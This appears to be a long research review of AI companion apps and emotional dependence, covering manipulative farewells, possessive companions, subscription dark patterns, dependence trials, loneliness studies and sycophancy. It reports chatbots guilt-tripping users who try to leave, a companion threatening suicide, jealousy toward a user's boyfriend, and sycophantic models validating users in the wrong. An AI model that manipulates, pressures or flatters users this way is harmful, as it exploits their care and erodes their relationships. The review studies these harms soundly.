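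Real conversations would be better evidence, but few researchers can get them because people's chats are usually private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team working from court documents and simulated users instead. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses real users' logs. On average, the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long after a message from either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to invite them.

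### Jealousy and threats

Interviews can reveal behaviour that a short test would miss. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. Thirteen of them also shared extracts from their chats.

One woman told her Character.AI companion that she had a boyfriend, and it asked why she had "another man". She began calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" instead, and the companion responded slightly better. When she visited her boyfriend's city, she said, the companion sent phone notifications asking where she was and saying, "I could be better." She didn't share her chats, so this account relies on her memory.

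Another woman's companion, also on Character.AI, told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to discourage her from trying again. A third woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should.

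General-purpose assistants can behave similarly once users treat them as partners. One man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He then tried to find out what was worrying it.

Chen and Hiniker recruited people through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some who had posted publicly about their companions. People with dramatic stories may have been more likely to take part, so the interviews can't show how common jealousy or threats are. But they do show how such messages can affect a person's behaviour over weeks. For example, the woman with the boyfriend changed what she called him to avoid an argument with the app.

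### Paid features

Companion apps can also use a simulated relationship to sell things. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues followed the same script on five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. They recorded each app from the first screen to the cancellation of a paid subscription, and two researchers separately annotated most of each recording.

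They counted 276 instances of dark patterns, meaning designs that alter people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense. Many were ordinary sales tricks, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Others depended on the relationship:

- Paradot told the user that it was creating memories of their conversations, then presented an offer to upgrade when the user tried to look at them.
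- Replika put the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, and the avatar reacted happily when the user bought something for it.
- Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the relationship a level, which rose as the user did certain things and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

The researchers also told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply began, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats", and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character made a slightly reproachful remark and walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

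These replies, one per app, are too few to estimate a rate or rank the apps. They do show that apps outside the Harvard audit also behave this way, including when a user cancels a subscription and the company has money at stake. Counts of dark patterns also depend on judgement. The annotators disagreed about 12% of the patterns that fell outside their established categories, including whether to count a character's thanks for a purchase.

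### Children and teenagers

Young people have had access to many of these products. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a flirtatious companion in xAI's Grok app that would engage in sexually explicit role-play. Apple's version of the app was reportedly rated for ages 12 and over when the companion came out. The paper also mentions Curio's talking soft toys, which use a language model and are meant for children aged three and up.

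Researchers know much less about how manipulative farewells affect children. All of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments used adults, and they list adolescents as a priority for future work. A teenager may find it harder to recognise a guilt trip or to walk away from one, but the experiments did not test this. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends designs that let conversations end naturally, let users delete memories or leave without guilt, and avoid suggesting that users are responsible for the AI's needs.

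### Do companies intend it?

A manipulative reply could have several causes. The company might have instructed the model to discourage users from leaving, or trained it on engagement and got such replies without asking for them. The model might have learned clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction. Or the person who created the character might have made it possessive on purpose.

User-made characters complicate the audit. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where users had created many of the characters, the researchers chose at random from the popular ones on the screen. A vampire who grabs the user's arm may be behaving as its creator wrote it, and some people will have chosen it for that reason. The companion that threatened suicide in Chen and Hiniker's study was also a user's creation, based on a mentally ill character from a book. However, Replika offers a single companion and still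 had a rate of 31%. Companies that host user-made characters also decide which ones to promote.

The differences between apps suggest that the profit motive leads to manipulative replies, but they don't prove it. Flourish, which scored zero, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it had no paid extras at the time of the audit. Its score shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and its users, so the profit motive may not be what caused their replies. Chai is hard to explain by the profit motive alone, because it had openly selected replies for engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps.

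De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the messages arise or whether designers are aware of them. Some companies may never have thought about the messages. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of companion users, concludes that current platforms treat these relationships as indefinite by default, with no deliberate thought given to how they end.

The companies have said little in public. Replika told the magazine *Wired* in 2025 that its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages them to take breaks. That could be true of most conversations, but 31% of Replika's replies in the audit were manipulative. Character.AI told *Wired* that it had not reviewed the study.

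Better evidence of intent would have to come from inside the companies: the instructions given to the models, the rewards used in training, and any tests that compared different answers to a goodbye. Rauh and colleagues avoid the problem by using a definition of dark patterns that applies whatever the designer intended. This makes sense for deciding what to fix, because a guilt trip feels the same to the user whether a manager planned it or a model learned it from novels. The definition also leaves companies little excuse, since any of them could search its own logs for the same 60 farewell phrases and read its characters' replies.

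## How emotional dependence develops

A manipulative goodbye can keep someone chatting for an extra minute or two, but emotional dependence develops more slowly. Dependence means a need that harms the rest of a person's life, so being fond of a chatbot or using it every day is not enough. Suppose the employee who lost the promotion gets a kind reply along with the resignation letter, and comes back the next night to talk about work. This could be the start of a useful habit or of dependence, and the two may look much the same for the first few weeks.

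### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, which means getting pleasure from it, and wanting it, which means feeling an urge to have it again. People usually want what they like, but not always. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge used this distinction to explain why people with drug addictions may crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. Conversely, rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still seem to enjoy sugar placed in their mouths but won't go and get it.

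Repeated conversations with a chatbot could separate liking from wanting in a milder way. Novelty wears off, so the tenth compliment is less pleasant than the first. The user also learns that the chatbot is always available when they feel low, and feeling low may become a cue to open the app. By the fourth week, the employee might enjoy the conversations less but find it harder to skip one.

### A trial of friendlier and colder chatbots

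*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of this idea so far. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how far a chatbot presented itself as a friend, which they call relationship-seeking behaviour. This includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure.

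They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity much like the emotion vectors found in Claude. To find it, they collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. They then trained a vector that made the friendly replies more likely when added to the activity at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, and the distant replies more likely when subtracted:

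steered activity = normal activity + λ × vector

The multiplier λ set how relationship-seeking the model was. At +1 it was most relationship-seeking, at 0 it was unchanged, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different manner, scores moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale for models with written instructions, but by less than 0.25 for strongly steered models.

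In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one session, 91% stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

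### What changed over four weeks

The table compares the two friendly doses with the two cold ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of friendly models | Trend over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Lead did not change significantly |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with friendly models |
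| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with friendly models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only before and after the month |

The friendly models' lead in engagingness shrank because people slowly tired of them and came to find the cold models more engaging. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. A company that relied on a one-day test or thumbs-up ratings would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendlier model a month later.

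The sadness measure, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, is their main evidence of wanting. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model altogether. Some of it may reflect the approaching end of the study rather than a craving that grew all month. The 6-point gap between friendly and cold models is more reliable because the study was ending for everyone.

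The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't rely on people's descriptions of their feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. After a month of use, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. However, friendly models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

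Kirk and colleagues also checked whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less, the pattern that the researchers associate with dependence. Friendly models made this pattern more common, with one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones. There was one extra case for every 11 people when those who discussed personal matters with friendly models were compared with those who discussed politics with cold ones.

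The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone who was slightly sadder and slightly more bored on the last Friday could fall into this group without neglecting work or friends. The 23% figure therefore can't be read as the share of users who became dependent.

After four weeks, friendly models had no measurable effect on psychosocial health, which the researchers assessed with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm was tiny at most, though a few people could have been affected more strongly. Friendly models improved people's mood slightly more during each conversation, by 2.5 points, but this advantage also faded.

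The trial has two limitations that make its results harder to apply to real products. The main comparison is with models steered to be colder than normal, so an ordinary assistant would probably show smaller differences. Steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People may have become attached to the model as much because it agreed with them as because it acted like a friend.

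### The most appealing dose

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked when friendliness was set around λ = +0.5, and fell at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may be charmed by a chatbot that makes a joke but put off by one that reminisces about its childhood.

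This offers little reassurance, because ordinary models were not far from the most appealing dose. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the most appealing dose.

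A product can therefore encourage attachment without seeming strange or extreme. Asking users whether the chatbot is too friendly would also be unlikely to reveal the danger, because the level of friendliness they liked best was the one that produced the most attachment.

The trend may not have continued. In the EUDAIMONIA tests, the newest Grok model broke rules against companion-like behaviour far less often than Grok-3 had. Those tests used different prompts and rules, so their results can't be added to the trend line, but they suggest that companies can reverse the trend when they try.

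### Emotional topics and memory

At the start, people rated personal conversations 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than political ones. Both gaps shrank over the month, and people rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful on average. Yet reliance, which combined acting on the model's advice with wishing to consult it between sessions, was 8.6 points higher for personal conversations, and this gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People also grew more comfortable sharing private information.

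Part of the difference in reliance is unsurprising, because people who discuss their marriage with a chatbot get much more advice they can act on right away than people who debate tax policy with it. But this doesn't explain why the gap widened, or why people who had discussed personal matters were 7.5 points keener on future AI companionship.

They also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations didn't necessarily do harm, because people who had them for a month were no better or worse off than people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics for a month were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations took the place of something more beneficial. This explanation is tentative because they didn't randomly assign people to one session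 or a month of sessions.

Memory made surprisingly little difference. In half the conversations, the model received summaries of what the user had told it before. People noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 without the summaries. But memory didn't significantly affect how much they liked the model or their psychosocial health, and it mostly had no detectable effect on other outcomes. It raised ratings of the model as a friend by 3 points, while a friendly manner raised them by 14. A friendly manner also created an illusion of memory, as people whose model remembered nothing rated it 13 points more personalised if it was friendly.

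Google DeepMind researchers later focused on personalisation in a shorter trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, and another group's received a profile of the user that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire. The rest got no personalisation.

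How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The two kinds of personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, but in different ways. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so changes over the five days could partly reflect the daily questionnaires or growing familiarity with the task. The chatbot was also more restrained than it might have been, because Akbulut and colleagues had rewritten its instructions after it sometimes escalated the emotional tone of conversations in a pilot.

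Neither trial lasted long enough to show what happens when a chatbot remembers years of someone's life. People who switched to another product would then have to start again with a chatbot that knows nothing about them, which could keep them attached to the first one even if memory does little to attract them in the first month.

### Heavy users

The best-known evidence linking heavy use to dependence comes from a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a professional "neutral" voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). Of the 2,539 people they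 recruited, 981 completed the study.

People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month more emotionally dependent on it and reported more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. They were also lonelier and socialised less. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, but one person averaged nearly 28. Dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

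Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voice and topic, but each person decided how long to talk, which makes the link with heavy use hard to interpret. Longer use might have made people more dependent, people who were becoming dependent might have used ChatGPT more, or something else might have caused both. If the employee had been in the trial and lost the promotion in the second week, they might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also felt worse by the fourth. The researchers adjusted for people's scores near the start, but this can't account for a setback that came later.

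The March version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reported that people who used either voice mode were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time, although these advantages shrank with heavy use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, and only the link with heavier voluntary use remains.

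The revised conclusion is safer. The engaging voice led people to spend longer with the assistant, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 with text, so comparing people who spent the same amount of time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who typed for six minutes was an unusually keen text user, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group.

The extra time also provides a weak test of whether use causes dependence. The engaging voice added almost two minutes of use a day but had no significant effect on dependence in the revised analysis. If time alone were very harmful, some difference might have shown up. But two minutes is a small increase, and the voice could have had some benefit that offset any harm. A better trial would randomly assign people daily limits of, say, five minutes or an hour, though pushing people towards the amount of use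 that researchers suspect is harmful would be ethically awkward.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined use outside the trial. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million real conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support, without any person reading them. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

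Even among these heavy users, most conversations were not emotional. On most measures, the majority of users set off the classifier rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth set it off regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group. Its small size is consistent with OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of weekly users seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

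Most heavy users' conversations stayed about as emotional over time or became less so, but a small number of people showed a clear rise. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in these people's lives had caused it. In their survey of 4,076 users, heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend. Those who did call it a friend had more emotional conversations, so the classifiers were probably detecting something real.

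Phang and colleagues also divided the participants in the MIT trial into tenths by total usage time. The heaviest users had significant increases in dependence and problematic use. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which is the condition most like a companion app.

### Feeling responsible for the chatbot

People can also find it hard to leave a chatbot because they think it needs them. *Too human and not human enough* (2022), a study of 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum, found that dependent users often attended to the app's supposed needs and feelings. Dependence on a video game is different because players don't usually worry about hurting the game. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, points to designs that encourage this concern, such as companions that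 seem to need a daily visit and features that users unlock by talking more.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that chatbots' guilt trips exploit users' motivation to care for others. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in distress. De Freitas predicts that guilt trips will work better on users who are already attached, and that users who feel responsible for a chatbot will have less care left for other people.

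De Freitas's own farewell experiments give this theory only limited support, since guilt didn't explain why people kept talking. But those people had just met the companion, and the theory is mainly about long relationships. An experiment with established users would be a much better test.

### Attachment, addiction or neither?

In psychology, a person who is attached to someone stays close to them, turns to them for comfort, is distressed by separation, and gains from them the confidence to explore the world. This is more than liking someone or spending a lot of time with them. De Freitas argues that people's relationships with AI companions have all four of these features, but the evidence for each is uneven.

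| Feature | Evidence that De Freitas cites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close | Interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked | Few people, and habit could explain the same behaviour |
| Distress at separation | Sad and angry forum posts after Replika changed | People who minded most were probably most likely to post |
| Comfort | Experiments in which talking to a companion briefly relieved loneliness | Many things are comforting without being attachment figures |
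| Confidence to explore | A six-week study in which students who used a wellbeing app felt more connected to their university | Little comparison with other kinds of support |

De Freitas agrees that the evidence for the last feature is the most tentative. The features also come largely from separate studies, so it is unclear how many users show all four.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025. They used the same four features of attachment as De Freitas. To identify problematic use, they looked for people who had lost control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continued despite real harm. They concluded that the studies showed meaningful bonds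 but did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much evidence is needed to use the word "attachment", and less about what users do. De Freitas is willing to combine signs from different studies, while the reviewers wanted to know what each study had measured. The reviewers' standard is better for deciding whether someone has a disorder, but it doesn't show that attachment or addiction is absent. The review is also limited because, according to Dolan, the original search records had not survived and the 12 studies are not a complete set.

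Other researchers are more willing to call it addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Their article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so this is more a hypothesis than a tested finding. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 posts by teenagers that found all six standard components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and a need for increasing use. These appeared across the posts as a whole, not necessarily in any one teenager.

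Questionnaires often make the dispute worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that many scales of "AI dependence" adapt questions about social media or smartphones and may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is reliance on a tool to get things done. A programmer who would be anxious if Claude went offline the day before a deadline could score highly without feeling any affection for it. A widow who talks to Replika every evening might give the same answers out of emotional attachment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, describes research that treats feeling "incomplete" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond, but the programmer might also report that feeling without having such a bond.

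Heavy use isn't a good substitute for these scales. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* argues that researchers should not treat intensive use as a disorder in itself. It is more useful to look at what happens when the person tries to cut down. If the employee can skip a week for a holiday, an hour a day may be harmless. If they keep cancelling plans with friends to talk to the chatbot and can't stop, they need help whether or not psychologists agree that it is an addiction.

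### When a model changes or disappears

Chatbot updates show how people react to losing a chatbot involuntarily. In early 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion had become a different person. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* discusses a study of forum posts in which these users described grief, anger and a sense of loss. The paper compares their reactions to addiction withdrawal but notes that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition.

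The comparison with withdrawal is weaker than it sounds, because people also grieve for friends and pets, and nobody takes that grief as a sign of addiction. Distress after losing a chatbot shows that it mattered to the person, but not whether the relationship was good for them.

De Freitas and three co-authors compared posts about the Replika change with posts about OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health, and more often described the companion as completely gone. In both groups, signs of poor mental health and a wish for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure.

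The difference fits how close users felt to each product. In surveys, Replika users felt closer to their companion than in any human relationship except with a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to the assistant than in any of their human relationships. These are averages, and some people did form strong bonds with GPT-4o. A general-purpose assistant may have far more attached users than Replika in total, even if they make up a smaller share of its users.

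The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing it than at losing the other products, which suggests that they were imagining grief and not just annoyance at a cancelled service. People often predict their own feelings badly, so the forum posts are a useful check on these answers, even though they come from the most upset users.

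De Freitas recommends that companies avoid abrupt updates because inconsistent support can make attached users anxious. But companies sometimes have good reason to change a model. For example, an update that makes a chatbot less flattering may protect most users and still distress those who depended on the flattery. Advance notice, a period when both versions are available, and a way to save old conversations would soften the loss while still letting the company retire a harmful model.

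## Effects on loneliness and human relationships

Many people who depend on a chatbot are lonely, but that doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. Loneliness is the unpleasant gap between the social connection a person has and what they want. A chatbot could narrow or widen that gap in several ways. Suppose the employee who lost the promotion tells a chatbot about work every evening.

- Relief. The employee feels heard and goes to bed less lonely.
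- Practice. They rehearse telling their partner how upset they are, and the real conversation goes better.
- Displacement. They would otherwise have phoned a friend, and now they don't.
- A raised standard. They still see the friend, but the friend interrupts and sometimes disagrees. After a month with a chatbot that does neither, the friend seems a poor listener.

If chatting with an assistant relieves loneliness, loneliness scores should fall soon after a chat. If it gives users practice at talking with people, they should spend more or better time with others, and if it displaces that contact, they should spend less. If it raises the standard users expect of people, they could spend as much time with others as before but be less satisfied with it. More than one of these effects can happen at once. For example, an employee who feels better after an evening chat may not phone anyone as a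 result.

### Relief after a chat

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested whether a chatbot could relieve loneliness by having people spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some talked to an earlier version of Jessie, the companion from the farewell experiments, that ran on a GPT-3 model. Others talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person. The rest talked to another participant, used YouTube or sat alone doing nothing. The table shows each group's average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

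| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, but that person was a stranger doing the same paid task, not a friend. Loneliness fell more among people who thought the chatbot was human, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers left out the 63% who weren't fooled. Those who were fooled may have had better conversations. The groups are also small because about half of the 601 recruits failed a question about the survey and were excluded, though the results were similar with them included.

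In a second experiment, 314 people completed seven days of talking to a GPT-4 version for 15 minutes a day. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 afterwards, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. Loneliness also declined slowly over the week, but the chatbot probably didn't cause this decline, because it was at least as fast in a comparison group that only answered questions. Most of the relief after a chat seems to have worn off by the next day, and De Freitas later described it as "acute rather than durable".

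A third experiment, with 1,381 people, helps explain the relief. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with the companion, by 2.1 points with a formal assistant based on the same model, and not at all with a bot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant. Feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the chatbots seemed. However, the researchers had told the assistant to avoid emotional responses, so an ordinary general-purpose assistant would probably provide more relief than this one did.

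People who answer the same loneliness questions before and after a friendly chat may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues reduced this problem in a final experiment by asking only afterwards, and they still found a benefit.

### Two or three weeks with a chatbot

Two randomised trials found no sign that people who talked to a chatbot every day became less lonely over time, as would be expected if the relief accumulated.

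Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Texting Sam was no better at reducing loneliness than writing in the journal.

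This is consistent with the 15-minute experiment, in which a stranger and a chatbot did about equally well. Over two weeks, a stranger at the same university can become a friend and introduce the student to others, which a chatbot can't do. De Freitas notes that the paired students had also met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. These are good reasons not to treat the trial as a pure comparison of human and AI texting, but they matter less to a university that wants to help lonely students, because it could arrange the meeting too.

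In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about belonging and time with others) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

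The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. The earlier difference could mean that the chatbot encouraged people to seek company, or that it reminded them of what they were missing.

The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It is good evidence that three weeks of Replika doesn't greatly change the average person's social life, but it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the larger trials below.

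### Practice for human contact

Some people use companions to practise social interactions, including 18% of American teenagers in a survey cited by De Freitas. The six-week study of a wellbeing app, in which students came to feel more connected to their university, also found that they became less lonely than students who received no intervention. Any regular activity might have had the same effect.

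Guingrich and Graziano's trial provides more detailed but weaker evidence. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with friends and family (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). They were also more likely to have wanted company at the start. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting connection leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, and that seeing it this way increases its effect on their relationships.

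But seeing Replika as humanlike was not related to scores on the social health questionnaire, and the people who reported large benefits did not have measurably better social lives. Some of those who played word games also saw the game as humanlike, and they too tended to report that it had affected their relationships. A word game is unlikely to change friendships, so part of this pattern probably reflects how people answer questionnaires.

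### When friends seem less understanding

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 American adults in total, that tested whether an agreeable chatbot raises the standard people apply to each other. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users, while the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two studies also included a challenging version that argued back.

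The first three studies examined separate parts of the idea:

1. When 228 people described a problem, they wanted much more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted practical advice about equally from both.
2. Another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding and validation than the neutral one, but no higher for practical advice. It was therefore better at providing the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends.
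3. After a similar conversation, 592 people imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, often about questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. The difference is small (0.20 standard deviations), but the time they spent with others did not change. The result therefore fits better with people expecting more from their social interactions than with the chatbot replacing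 those interactions.

The sycophantic version also made people feel almost as well understood by AI as by other people. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. People who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. Statistically, the narrower gap in feeling understood explained 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

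That explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt. People with the sycophantic version also didn't feel significantly less understood by others than those with the neutral version, although one might expect them to if their standards had risen. The group without a chatbot answered questions only at the start and end of the study, so their answers can't show what weekly satisfaction scores would have been without AI.

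The effects weren't concentrated among people with few social ties or high trust in AI, which suggests that flattery is also a concern for people who aren't isolated.

In the last study, 500 people exchanged a few messages with all three versions and chose which one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, well above the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Three exchanges are a poor guide to what people would choose after a month, since liking for friendlier models faded in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but a better guide to which product people would pick when trying new ones.

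### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot's advice can also affect a relationship. If the employee snapped at Sam in a meeting, a friend might suggest an apology, while a sycophantic assistant might say that anyone would have done the same.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

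They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic version were afterwards more convinced that they were right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Both effects were larger in the other experiment, in which people read about an invented conflict.

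People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Users would reward the most harmful replies, as in the earlier evidence on training with user ratings.

The effect may have arisen partly because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In a later study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. The loss of honest disagreement may therefore matter more than the added praise, although the two studies also measured different things.

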